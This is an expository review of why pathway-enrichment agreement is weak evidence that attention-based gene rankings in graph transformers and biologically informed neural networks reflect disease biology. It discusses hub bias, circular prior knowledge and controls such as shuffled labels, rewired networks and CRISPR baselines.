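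Measurement noise weakens correlations, so it can remove edges from a co-expression network. If two genes have a true correlation of 0.8 but noise makes up half of the measured variance of each, the observed correlation is 0.4. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance, it is 0.72. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the edge only in the second case. Highly expressed genes usually have proportionally less noise, so they tend to have more edges, and many of them belong to a few basic pathways. Ribosomal genes are among the most active in nearly every cell, which may help explain why the ribosome was the most significant pathway in NETRA's ranking.

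Highly variable genes pose a similar problem, since many studies select them for the graph and models can easily learn from them. Much of the variation between brain samples comes from their mixture of cells; for example, a sample with more neurons has higher levels of hundreds of neuronal genes. A model that learns this mixture may give these genes high attention, and the enrichment analysis will then find synapse pathways. The finding would be correct but mostly reflect how many neurons the samples contained.

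Research effort can create a link between a protein's degree and its number of annotations even when there is no such link in the biology. Suppose two proteins each have 50 interaction partners and ten functions, but researchers have discovered 80 per cent of the partners and functions for the first protein and only 10 per cent for the second. The databases then list 40 partners and eight functions for the first, and five partners and one function for the second. Gillis and Pavlidis leave open whether the genes at the top of their list, such as the inflammation gene TNF, really have more functions or have just been studied more.

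Some methods try to correct for study bias. Kersting, Bucheron and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow*, compared six methods that start from known disease genes, called seeds, and add related genes from an interaction network. One method, ROBUST, has a version that penalises heavily studied proteins. This version did worse than the original at recovering seeds that were left out one at a time. Kersting and colleagues suggest that the penalty falls on disease genes because researchers have studied them more. A ranking that reduces study bias may therefore look worse against existing knowledge, even if it is better at finding neglected genes.

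*Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) describes predictions for well-annotated genes as likely to be correct but generic. A gene with many functions is more likely than others to have whichever function is under study.

### One signal in several pathways

Significant results for several related pathways add less evidence the more genes the pathways share, though they often seem to confirm each other. In the earlier example, a pathway contained 200 of the 10,000 background genes and ten of the top 100, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003. Suppose five pathways of this size all contain the same ten genes and no others from the top 100. Each has the same p-value, and if the results were independent, the probability of all five occurring by chance would be about $2 \times 10^{-23}$. Because they all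 depend on the same ten genes, the evidence is no stronger than for one pathway.

Correcting for multiple testing does not solve this problem. The Benjamini–Hochberg method does not account for how many separate findings the significant results represent. When five pathways share the same small p-value, each passes the significance threshold more easily than if only one had it.

Such overlaps are common in disease databases. Shared tubulin genes linked several diseases in NETRA's results, and KEGG's maps for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases also share many genes of the respiratory chain, which supplies cells with energy. If a model gave these genes high attention, perhaps because their expression is high and closely correlated, the enrichment results would link these three diseases too.

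### Prior knowledge in the edges, features and gene list

Validation becomes circular when the knowledge used to check a model also helped to produce its ranking. The most direct route is to use pathway membership as edges, as Amogel does. Suppose a graph joins every pair of genes that share a pathway. Gene X belongs to five pathways of 50 genes each, and all the other members belong to only one. Each of them has 49 neighbours and, with uniform attention, gives X a weight of 1/49. Gene X receives

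$$5 \times 49 \times \tfrac{1}{49} = 5$$

while every other gene receives about 0.98. In this graph, the incoming attention of an untrained model is roughly a count of each gene's pathways, much like the multifunctionality score.

Prior knowledge can also enter through a gene's input features. *Integrating Prior Knowledge Using Transformer for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* describes GRNPT, a model that represents each gene by 1,536 numbers that a language model computed from the NCBI database's text about the gene. This gives the model useful information about genes with few measurements. But the NCBI's text on APP, for example, mentions its role in Alzheimer's disease. If a model with such features ranked APP highly, the ranking might reflect the text rather than the expression data. NETRA's GO-based network edges create a similar problem.

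Enrichment can also arise because interaction databases and pathway databases draw on the same evidence. If an experiment shows that a protein binds to part of a signalling pathway, one database may record the interaction and another may assign the protein to the pathway. The same experiment then contributes to both the model's input and the enrichment check. STRING, which both NETRA and Amogel use, also imports data from curated pathway databases and searches the literature for genes mentioned together.

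In *DOMINO*, Levi, Elkon and Shamir (2021) tested methods that search interaction networks for groups of active genes. To reduce the direct overlap between the data and the GO annotations used to check the results, they removed genes from a GO term if the annotation relied on a physical interaction, an expression pattern, a genetic interaction or the effect of a mutation. This cannot correct for researchers' choice of which genes to study.

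Database coverage also affects which genes can rank highly. In a dataset used in *Single-Cell Multimodal Prediction via Transformers*, only 13,101 of 22,050 genes have interactions in STRING, so the other 41 per cent have no edges in the prior network. The model therefore adds global attention, which lets these genes exchange information with the rest. In a model restricted to the network's edges, they could not rank highly because they could not receive attention from other genes.

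Selecting genes for their link to a disease before training, as in GOAT, can also make the results look more specific than they are. Kersting and colleagues found this effect in disease modules, which the methods they studied built by adding genes to a set of known disease genes, called seeds. With three of the six methods, modules for the same disease resembled each other even when they came from different interaction networks. When the researchers removed the seeds and compared only the added genes, this pattern largely disappeared for every method except DOMINO, which showed that the seeds supplied most of the specificity.

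### G2PT and the Gene Ontology

Some models build gene sets directly into their structure. *A genotype-phenotype transformer to assess and explain polygenic risk* (Lee, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, G2PT, which predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants. The paper's main example is the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol in the blood, a marker of insulin resistance. For this, the researchers used data on 423,888 UK Biobank participants and between 2,429 and 5,510 SNPs (single-letter differences in DNA), depending on the selection threshold.

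Attention in G2PT follows a fixed hierarchy. Each gene draws on the SNPs mapped to it, each biological process in GO draws on its genes, and broader processes then draw on narrower ones. Information then flows back down to the genes. Finally, a vector for the participant attends to all genes and processes, and the model predicts the trait.

Lee and colleagues correlate participants' attention to each process with their predicted trait values, separately for men and women. They measure the process's importance by averaging the absolute correlations rather than adding up incoming attention. Having many genes does not automatically make a process more important by this measure, and they found no significant correlation between importance and size. The 20 most important processes included cholesterol transport and lipid storage.

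Lee and colleagues selected SNPs for their association with the trait and removed GO processes with fewer than five genes linked to these SNPs. Every process the model could attend to therefore contained at least five genes with a statistical link to the trait, so it would have been surprising if its most attended processes had seemed unrelated to the trait. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that GO favours well-studied systems and contains many groups with nearly identical genes. They removed a process as redundant only if its genes exactly matched those of one of its subprocesses, so near-duplicates could remain.

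G2PT cannot identify a process that is missing from GO, but it can still give some GO processes more importance than others. It gave high importance to immunoglobulin (antibody) production, based on 18 SNPs that affect nine genes. Earlier genetic studies of the blood-fat trait had linked ten of these SNPs to it individually, but had not implicated the process. GO lists which genes are involved in antibody production but does not connect them to blood fats, so a link between the process and the trait would be a new finding.

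The finding is uncertain, however. One of the nine genes, RBP4, affects insulin resistance through a mechanism unrelated to antibodies. The process could therefore have received attention partly because GO includes RBP4 in it. Lee and colleagues cite studies of patients with immune deficiencies and of obese mice that fit the finding, but these explain it after the fact rather than test it.

G2PT can also favour one gene over another for the same SNP. One SNP lies closer to BUD13, an RNA-processing gene, but may also affect APOA5, a lipid-transport gene. The model favoured APOA5. Sequencing data not used to train the model also link APOA5, but not BUD13, to the trait, which is a real check on the result. But the model may have favoured APOA5 because GO lists it under lipid transport, in which case the sequencing data mainly confirm that the GO annotation is correct.

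### How Lee and colleagues validated G2PT

The best evidence concerns pairs of SNPs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, known as epistasis. For each of the 20 processes, Lee and colleagues looked for SNPs whose frequency differed between the 10 per cent of participants with the most attention to the process and the 10 per cent with the least. They then tested pairs of these SNPs in an ordinary regression model:

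$$y = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + a_{12}\,x_1 x_2 + \text{sex and age terms}$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the measured ratio, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the numbers of copies of the two variants. A nonzero $a_{12}$ indicates an interaction. Forty pairs passed this test after correction for multiple testing, including variants near APOA4 and CETP, two genes involved in cholesterol transport. The regression uses the measured trait and no attention weights, so its results could have contradicted the model's. But it used the same study population, so it does not show that the interactions would appear in other people.

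In the public Review Commons reports on the G2PT paper, *A genotype-phenotype transformer to assess and explain polygenic risk*, one reviewer objected that an interaction between two SNPs could be an artefact if one affects only triglycerides and the other only HDL. The logarithm removes much of this concern because it turns the ratio of triglycerides to HDL into a difference. If one variant raises triglycerides by 20 per cent and the other lowers HDL by 10 per cent, their effects add up on the log scale.

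Another reviewer warned of circular reasoning in the importance score, because processes that help a model predict will correlate with its predictions whether or not they cause the trait. This objection applies to claims about biology but not to explanations of the model, which should be connected with its predictions. In response, Lee and colleagues compared their scores with those of MAGMA, an established method for testing gene sets in genetic association data, and found a correlation of 0.26. This agreement is weak, and even strong agreement would not be independent confirmation, because MAGMA uses the same kind of data.

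They also simulated traits with known interactions. G2PT recovered interacting pairs reliably when both SNPs belonged to the same GO process, so its success depends partly on whether GO groups the right genes together. Under conditions resembling current genetic studies, with 400,000 participants, it could recover about 10 per cent of the interacting pairs if half of the pairs it reported were allowed to be false.

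The version of G2PT trained on type 2 diabetes was also tested on about 122,000 participants in All of Us, a separate American research programme, where it explained 2.5 per cent of the variance. This shows that some of its predictive ability carries over to other people, but it does not test whether the processes identified as important are the right ones.

A third reviewer pointed out that GO covers lipid biology unusually well and suggested testing traits from another field, such as schizophrenia. Lee and colleagues added LDL cholesterol and type 2 diabetes, both metabolic traits, so it remains unclear how well the approach works for traits with poorer coverage. They agreed with the first reviewer that attention weights are not causal evidence, and now present attention-based findings as hypotheses.

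### A cell-type model with pathway tokens

sICTA, introduced by Chen, Lu and Rao (2024), in *A self-training interpretable cell type annotation framework using specific marker gene*, assigns single cells to types such as pancreatic beta cells. Its attention covers pathways instead of genes. The model first turns a cell's gene expression $x$ into one number per pathway:

$$t = (W \odot M)\,x$$

$W$ contains learned weights, and the mask $M$ contains a 1 where a gene belongs to a pathway and a 0 where it does not. The model multiplies the two matrices entry by entry ($\odot$), so genes outside a pathway do not affect its number. The pathways come from the GSEA database. The model repeats this step 100 times with different weights, which gives each pathway a vector of 100 numbers, called a token. The model predicts the cell type from an additional token, which represents the whole cell and attends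 to the pathway tokens.

The name of a pathway that gets high attention can be misleading. Suppose one pathway contains genes A and B, another contains B and C, and only B distinguishes the cell types. Both pathway tokens can carry the information from B, so the model could use either, and chance differences in training might decide which gets more attention. A high weight on a pathway with 50 genes may also reflect just one of them.

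Prior knowledge also enters through the training labels. To train sICTA, Chen and colleagues score each cell by its expression of known marker genes and convert the scores into cell-type probabilities, which they use in place of expert labels. Later rounds of training use the model's own predictions. Insulin is a standard marker of beta cells, so this training strongly favors attention to pathways that contain the insulin gene.

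Chen and colleagues checked the attention weights on a dataset of human pancreas cells. Clusters based on the weights matched the cell types closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But sICTA learned to separate these cell types, and it makes its predictions through the attention layer that produces the weights. Random gene sets of the same sizes might also have produced weights that separate the cells, and the main results do not include this comparison.

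Chen and colleagues then searched the literature for the top three pathways of each cell type and found that 62 per cent of the associations matched earlier experiments. One cannot tell whether this is a good result without knowing how often random pathways would match. The remaining 38 per cent could be errors or discoveries, and a literature search cannot distinguish them. sICTA could still find an unexpected difference between cell types, as long as it involves a pathway in the database, but confirming it would require new evidence.

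### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Researchers can also introduce circularity after training, by choosing which analysis to report once they know the results. Even with a correct adjustment for multiple testing, a random ranking can have a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one significant pathway. Trying three databases with three cut-offs gives nine analyses. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would find a significant pathway would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37 per cent. In practice they overlap, so the figure is lower, but still above 5 per cent. For example, readers cannot tell which of the two cut-offs in the Amogel paper Tan and colleagues had planned to use.

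Choosing which pathway to emphasise causes a separate problem that the false discovery rate does not account for, because all the significant pathways may be truly enriched. Suppose 30 of 300 pathways are significant and ten of the 300 would look plausible for the disease under study. Even if significance were unrelated to plausibility, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one plausible pathway was significant.

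### Enriched terms from shuffled data

Long before graph transformers, biologists combined gene networks with experimental data using active module methods. These methods score each gene, for example by how much its expression differs between patients and controls, and search the network for connected groups of high-scoring genes. Researchers then usually test these groups, called modules, for enrichment.

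Levi and colleagues tested whether this enrichment depends on the experimental data. They ran six methods on ten gene expression datasets and ten sets of results from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which look for genetic variants linked to a trait. Most tests used a network of about 3,000 proteins and 5,000 interactions, and all the network's genes served as the background. They then kept the network the same but shuffled the scores randomly among the genes, typically 5,000 times, and repeated the whole analysis each time.

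Many GO terms were significant even with shuffled scores. Levi and colleagues therefore accepted a term only if its enrichment in the real data was stronger than in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles. The table gives the average share of significant terms that passed for each method, including DOMINO, which they designed to reduce the problem.

| Method | Gene expression | GWAS |
|---|---|---|
| jActiveModules (greedy) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
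| KeyPathwayMiner | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| jActiveModules (simulated annealing) | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| BioNet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| HotNet2 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| NetBox | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DOMINO | 0.89 | 0.84 |

For the greedy version of jActiveModules, only about one in twenty significant terms in the expression data passed. The method would often have reported the others without the real data, though they may still be relevant to the experiment. In a breast cancer experiment, for example, terms related to steroid hormones passed, while a general term for the start of gene transcription did not. The results for DOMINO need some caution because Levi and colleagues developed both DOMINO and the measure.

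Connected genes often share functions, so any method that selects connected groups will find some enrichment. When Levi and colleagues searched for modules using the network alone, they found enrichment for 2,450 of 6,573 GO terms (37 per cent). These terms appeared often in the results of the other methods, but they did not fail the shuffling test more often than other terms, so removing them would not solve the problem. The cause must also lie in the methods or the distribution of scores, and Levi and colleagues say it needs further study.

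### Rewired networks

Shuffling the scores shows whether the experimental data matter. To find out whether the individual edges matter, researchers can rewire the network while keeping each gene's degree, which is its number of neighbours. They replace two edges, such as A–B and C–D, with A–D and B–C, and repeat this many times. The rewired network contains almost no information about which genes interact, but its hubs still have as many neighbours as before.

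Gillis and Pavlidis used random networks of this kind to test predictions for individual GO groups. For a group related to interactions between organisms, the AUROC was 0.78 in the real network, with a p-value of about 0.035 against the random networks. For an oxygen-binding group, the AUROC was 0.67, but none of the 1,000 random networks did as well (p < 0.001). The oxygen-binding result was therefore better evidence that specific edges mattered, despite its lower AUROC.

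*On the limits of active module identification* (Lazareva, Baumbach and colleagues, 2021) compares the results of active module methods on real interaction networks and on random networks with the same degrees. The benchmark covered eight methods, according to Tel Aviv University's *DOMINO stars in an active module discovery benchmark* (2021). Except for DOMINO, the methods found no more biologically meaningful modules in the real networks than in the random ones. Lazareva and colleagues conclude that these methods learn mainly from degree and mostly fail to use the knowledge in the edges.

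Kersting and colleagues later reached a milder conclusion. They combined seed genes for five diseases with ten interaction networks, ran their six methods on all 50 combinations, and repeated each analysis on rewired networks. For most methods, the real and rewired modules had a median overlap below 0.3 (the number of shared genes divided by the number of genes in either module). None of the methods therefore relied on degree alone. But for all except DOMINO, the overlap tended to be greater in larger networks, and this trend was significant for three methods.

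The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Kersting and colleagues asked whether a method selects the same genes after rewiring, while Lazareva and colleagues asked whether the modules are equally meaningful. Rewiring might replace most genes in a module with other well-studied ones, in which case the overlap would be low but the enrichment could be just as strong.

None of these methods is a graph transformer, and a trained attention model may use the edges better. The evidence is still relevant because sparse graph transformers start from the same networks and are checked against the same gene sets. An ordinary enrichment analysis would also not have revealed these methods' failure.

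### When prior knowledge helps

Developers have good reasons to use prior knowledge. Data from a few hundred patients are too limited for a model to learn every relationship among thousands of genes, and known pathways narrow the possibilities. Amogel classified breast cancers more accurately with prior knowledge than without it. G2PT also predicted better with its full hierarchy than without parts of it, although most of the differences were modest. The knowledge that makes a model's enrichment results circular may also be what improves its predictions.

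Agreement with known biology is also a useful check for errors. Lee and colleagues used LPL, a gene with a well-known role in blood fats, as a positive control. They found that participants for whom the model gave high attention to LPL variants tended to have high predicted values of the trait. If a model of blood fats ignored all known lipid genes, its developers would have good reason to look for a mistake in the data or code.

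An enrichment check is better at detecting that a model has not learned the disease biology than at confirming that it has. Suppose 95 per cent of models that learned the biology would produce an enriched ranking, but so would 80 per cent of those that did not, because of hubs, well-annotated genes and built-in pathways. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of having learned the biology before the check, finding enrichment would raise that probability to only 54 per cent, while finding none would lower it to 20 per cent.

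Agreement with prior knowledge is therefore not enough to conclude that a model learned from its training data which pathways matter for the disease. The enrichment would also have to be stronger than what the same procedure produces with the same network and gene sets but no disease information.

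## Controls that test more than enrichment

In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran stricter controls on scGPT and Geneformer, two models that resemble graph transformers and learned from the gene expression of millions of single cells. Neither model receives a gene network. Each gene in a cell is a token, like a word in a text, and the genes attend to one another directly. No gene is therefore favoured for having more neighbours, as hubs are in a sparse graph transformer, and agreement with an interaction database cannot come from edges in the input.

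Most of the tests use a version of Geneformer with 18 layers and 18 attention heads per layer. Kendiukhov averaged the attention weight between two genes over the heads in a layer and then over cells, which gives each pair of genes one score per layer. Kendiukhov then tested separately whether these scores identify known regulatory links and whether they predict which genes respond when an experiment changes another gene's activity.

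### Recovering known regulatory links

The database TRRUST lists transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off, together with the genes they regulate. In K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells, Geneformer's attention distinguished TRRUST pairs from other pairs best in layer 15 (of layers 0 to 17), with an AUROC of 0.75. The correlation between the two genes' expression gave an AUROC of 0.65. Attention distinguished physical interactions from STRING best in the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.64. The TRRUST result is based on only 175 pairs, and it was weaker in other cell types. In brain cells the best layer reached 0.69, and in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, the average over 54 transcription factors was 0.56.

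Geneformer's attention would also have passed an ordinary enrichment test. The supplement to the preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines the 1,000 gene pairs with the most attention in each of five layers. In the last layer, the odds that such a pair shared a KEGG pathway were 3.7 times as high as for other pairs. Results for Reactome and the Gene Ontology were also significant.

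Part of the agreement with TRRUST comes from degree, the number of links each gene has, because TRRUST lists many targets for some transcription factors and only one or two for others. Kendiukhov shuffled the links but kept each gene's degree the same. For scores based on correlation, the AUROC was 0.76 with the real links and 0.69 with the shuffled ones, so degree accounted for 0.19 of the 0.26 above chance. In a separate analysis of attention in K562 cells, the AUROC was 0.66 with the real links and 0.63 with the shuffled ones, a statistically significant but small difference.

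Expression levels explain much of the rest. When Kendiukhov removed the part of each attention score that expression statistics could predict, the AUROC for TRRUST pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In another analysis, controlling only for the correlation between the two genes removed just 3 per cent of the association between attention and TRRUST. Attention therefore depends more on properties of the individual genes, such as how strongly cells express them, than on co-expression, contrary to what the preprint's title suggests.

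Averaging across cells can hide links that exist in only some of them, so Kendiukhov also computed scores within groups of similar cells before combining them. On real attention matrices from 497 brain cells, this raised the AUROC by up to 0.06 in one layer but did not improve the best layer.

### Predicting the effects of CRISPR experiments

To test the second claim, Kendiukhov used a large experiment on K562 cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time with CRISPR interference. For each of 280 such genes, Kendiukhov measured how well the attention scores predicted which other genes' expression would change. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 for this test in advance because it had performed best on the brain cells.

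Three of the comparison scores were properties of the possible target gene: its variance, its mean expression and its dropout rate (the share of cells in which the experiment failed to detect it). None of these depends on which gene the researchers perturbed, so each ranks the possible targets the same way in all 280 experiments. The lower part of the table shows a logistic regression that combines the three properties, and the change when the attention score is added.

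| Score | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mean expression | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the perturbed gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Three gene properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than correlation and much worse than variance. The regression covered 559,720 pairs, each made up of a perturbed gene and a possible target gene, which was enough to almost certainly detect an improvement of 0.005. Testing on target genes excluded from fitting, or replacing the regression with a more flexible method, did not change the conclusion.

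The RPE1 result shows how comparing attention with correlation alone could wrongly suggest that Geneformer had learned gene regulation. Across more than 1,100 perturbations, attention clearly beat correlation, but variance did better still, and attention again added almost no predictive power to the gene properties. Kendiukhov then compared each affected gene with five unaffected genes of similar mean, variance and dropout rate. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.57 and correlation's to 0.56, so most of attention's advantage had come from tracking the properties of the target genes more closely.

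The ranking also depended on the type of experiment. When researchers increased gene activity in K562 cells instead of reducing it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65, though this comparison covered only 77 genes.

### Disabling attention heads

Kendiukhov next ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each one matched TRRUST and disabled the best matches. If these heads carried the model's regulatory information, disabling them should have made the scores worse at predicting the CRISPR effects. Disabling the top 50 lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

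However, according to the preprint's supplement, disabling 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn. A more serious problem is that the AUROC in this experiment measures how well the remaining attention weights predict CRISPR effects, not the accuracy of the model's own predictions.

The position of the heads may also explain the result. The starting value of 0.704 is the figure for layer 13, which suggests that Kendiukhov took the weights from that layer. If so, disabling a head in layer 14 or later could not affect them, because information flows only towards later layers. This would explain why the AUROC stayed exactly the same when Kendiukhov disabled all 18 heads in layer 14, and when he disabled the feed-forward steps in layers 13 to 15, which also come after layer 13's attention. Disabling the feed-forward step in layer 8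 lowered the AUROC by 0.005. Agreement with TRRUST is highest in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have been too late to affect the weights, while a random selection would include more early ones.

Kendiukhov disabled heads in scGPT and measured how well the resulting attention recovered TRRUST links. The table shows the fall in AUROC, with the standard deviation across random selections.

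| Tissue | 20 heads that best match TRRUST | 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 ± 0.045 |

The differences are well within the variation between random selections, so there is no sign that a few specialised heads hold the regulatory information. But this test, too, measures how well attention agrees with a database, so it does not show whether the models' outputs depend on the highlighted gene pairs.

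### A planted signal and the difference between the tasks

A finding that attention adds nothing could mean that the test couldn't detect an improvement. Kendiukhov checked this with simulated cells containing 300 genes, 20 of which each regulated six to eight others. All genes had the same variance, so variance could not reveal the targets. Adding pair scores to the gene properties now raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. With shuffled target labels, the change was between −0.04 and +0.06.

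The test can therefore detect a strong signal. The simulation provides less evidence that it can detect a weak one, because the simulation removed the competing information from variance that dominates the real data. The simulation also used no trained model, so it checks the statistical procedure rather than Geneformer.

Kendiukhov attributes the different results for the two claims to what each task measures. TRRUST records whether one gene regulates another, while a CRISPR experiment records whether a gene's expression changes detectably, which also depends on indirect effects and on how easily the target's expression varies. If gene A directly activates gene B but other regulators compensate when A's activity falls, B hardly changes even though the link is real. Another gene may respond to dozens of perturbations because its expression is high and variable, even if none of the perturbed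 genes regulates it directly. Attention could contain some information about direct targets that is too weak to improve predictions of CRISPR effects.

This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves limited support for treating attention weights as evidence of regulation. Researchers could use the weights to look for candidate links, but each gene's variance is a better predictor of an experiment's effect, at least in these two cell types.

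### What changes when a model is trained again

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different explanations. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, studied this in P-NET, a neural network without attention that predicts from a patient's mutations whether prostate cancer has spread. Its internal nodes represent genes and Reactome pathways, and a method called DeepLIFT gives each node an importance score.

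Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET 50 more times with different random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the published one. Many importance scores were similar, but others differed considerably. In each of the last two layers, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked only second in the retrained ones. Importance scores varied far more between repeated runs of DTox, a model of drug toxicity, with correlations between two runs ranging from −0.98 to 0.98. Of 25 biologically structured models that the researchers reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly by its developers.

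However, importance scores can agree between runs without reflecting the disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the patients' labels and retrained P-NET. The networks could no longer predict metastasis in new patients, but their importance scores were still consistent from run to run. These scores were also about as large as the original ones and had a correlation of 0.48 with them.

In another control, the researchers changed the input so that every gene predicted the label perfectly. All genes were then equally informative, yet some nodes consistently scored much higher because of the network's structure. Nodes reachable from many inputs tended to score higher, even though P-NET already corrects for a node's number of direct connections. Correcting an attention ranking by degree could likewise miss the influence of more distant connections.

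The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average score under shuffled labels from the average score under the real ones. The corrected score for AR, the androgen receptor gene central to prostate cancer, remained well above zero, while the score for TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, fell below zero. P-NET may still use TP53 to predict metastasis. Many tumours have TP53 mutations, so a network may also use them to fit random labels.

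Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET separately on four types of cancer to check whether the correction makes the importance scores more specific. The correlations between the cancers' scores were 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and −0.02 to 0.47 after it, so the original scores evidently had a large component common to all four. Lower correlations alone do not show that the remaining differences are correct, because subtracting a noisy estimate can also lower correlations.

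### Perfect predictions with the wrong pathways

Even unlimited data may not make the internal scores unique. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026) tested this with a "teacher" network whose weights were known. A "student" network with identical connections, trained on noiseless data from the teacher, could reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly but did not recover the weights between genes and pathways or the activity of the pathways.

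Suppose a network multiplies gene A's expression by 2 to get a pathway's activity, and then multiplies that activity by 3 to get the output. A second network uses −2 and −3. Both outputs are six times the gene's expression, but as that expression increases, the pathway's activity rises in the first network and falls in the second.

*Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable property, that such networks can prune false interactions in their prior knowledge. This is compatible with the teacher–student result, because a network may learn to ignore a false connection while the weights on the remaining ones are still not unique.

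If attention ranks different genes first in two equally accurate models, neither ranking is the only one consistent with the data, though each may still be faithful to its own model.

### Four explanations of one cancer model

Planted signals, like those in the Infection benchmark, can test an explanation more directly than retraining can. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals in artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes. Some graphs had a single decisive node, while others had a five-node "pathway" or a "cascade" whose signal grew from node to node. They compared four explainers, none of which uses attention. The table shows the average share of the explanation that fell on the nodes carrying the signal. The last column shows the share those nodes would get if all nodes scored equally.

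| Planted signal | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Gradient | GNNExplainer | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Pathway | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The gradient and GNNExplainer did little better than assigning equal scores on pathways and cascades. Higgins and colleagues also report how often at least one signal node ranked in the top five. This test is easy to pass, because with five signal nodes among twelve, a random ranking would succeed 97 per cent of the time.

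The result also depended on the quality of the trained model. In a separate comparison of versions of relevance propagation, the model for the single-node task was right only 80 per cent of the time, and the same version put a 0.16 share of relevance on the decisive node instead of 0.65. An explainer that passes this test with one trained model may therefore fail it with another.

Higgins and colleagues then trained a graph network on gene expression from breast tumours and normal tissue, using STRING interactions as edges. Here they planted no signal, so nobody knows the correct explanation. For each explainer, they scored each gene by comparing the importance of its neighbourhood with that of distant parts of the network, then tested the top 100 genes for enrichment in Reactome pathways. The top genes were enriched for protein production with integrated gradients, signalling between neurons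 with the gradient, and the breakdown of drugs and other foreign substances with relevance propagation.

All of these results describe a single trained model, so at least some of them must be poor guides to what it relied on, but their enrichment p-values cannot show which. Higgins and colleagues prefer the immune and growth-factor pathways produced by a combination of explainers because these fit breast cancer better, which is an argument from plausibility. They also judged the combination by how highly it ranked four well-known cancer genes, but adjusting its weights improved these ranks, so they are not independent confirmation.

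The combination also did not clearly remove the influence of degree. Higgins and colleagues point out that degree explained 20 per cent of the variance in the integrated gradients scores but only 2 per cent for the combined score. Yet the rank correlation with degree rose from 0.72 for integrated gradients to 0.79 for the adjusted combination. The two measures give different results because a few genes have extreme combined scores. TP53 scored 1,071, while the other three cancer genes scored between 70 and 94. Such values dominate a calculation of variance but have no special effect on ranks, so the rank correlation is the relevant measure for a list of top genes.

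### Which control supports which claim

These experiments suggest matching each control to the claim it is meant to support. The table starts with the claim that training affected the ranking at all and ends with a claim about the disease itself. A model that passes a later test still needs the earlier ones, because they rule out different explanations.

| Claim | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
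|---|---|---|
| Training shaped the ranking | Untrained model | The untrained ranking is equally enriched |
| The ranking reflects the disease labels | Shuffled labels | Models trained on shuffled labels give equally strong enrichment |
| The specific edges matter | Rewired network | Enrichment is equally strong after rewiring |
| Attention adds to simple gene properties | Degree and expression baselines | A baseline does as well, or attention adds nothing to it |
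| The ranking does not depend on chance | Repeated training | The top genes change from run to run |
| The model relies on the top genes | Ablation against matched genes | Removing matched genes changes the output as much |
| The ranking can identify new disease genes | Held-out or later knowledge | New disease genes rank no higher than a baseline predicts |
| The top genes affect the disease process | Laboratory perturbation | Changing them has no more effect than changing matched genes |

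An untrained-model control keeps the architecture, network and input features but sets the learned weights to random starting values. The researcher then computes the ranking and its enrichment, repeating this with about twenty different starts to see how much the result varies. This control requires the least computation, and for a sparse graph transformer it shows directly how much of the enrichment comes from the graph. It is also easy to pass, because training on any task changes the attention weights. A difference from the untrained model therefore does not show that the model learned about the disease.

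Shuffling the labels means retraining the model and repeating the enrichment analysis for each shuffle. If $r$ of $B$ shuffled runs produce enrichment at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffled runs is as strongly enriched as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Any selection of genes by their link to the diagnosis must be repeated for each shuffle, or the real labels will still influence the result. For NETRA, which has no diagnoses, a comparison with healthy tissue could replace this control. The main weakness of shuffling is confounding. If the patients are older than the controls, the real labels contain information about age and the shuffled ones do not, so a model that has learned only age will pass. Shuffling diagnoses only among people of similar age reduces this problem.

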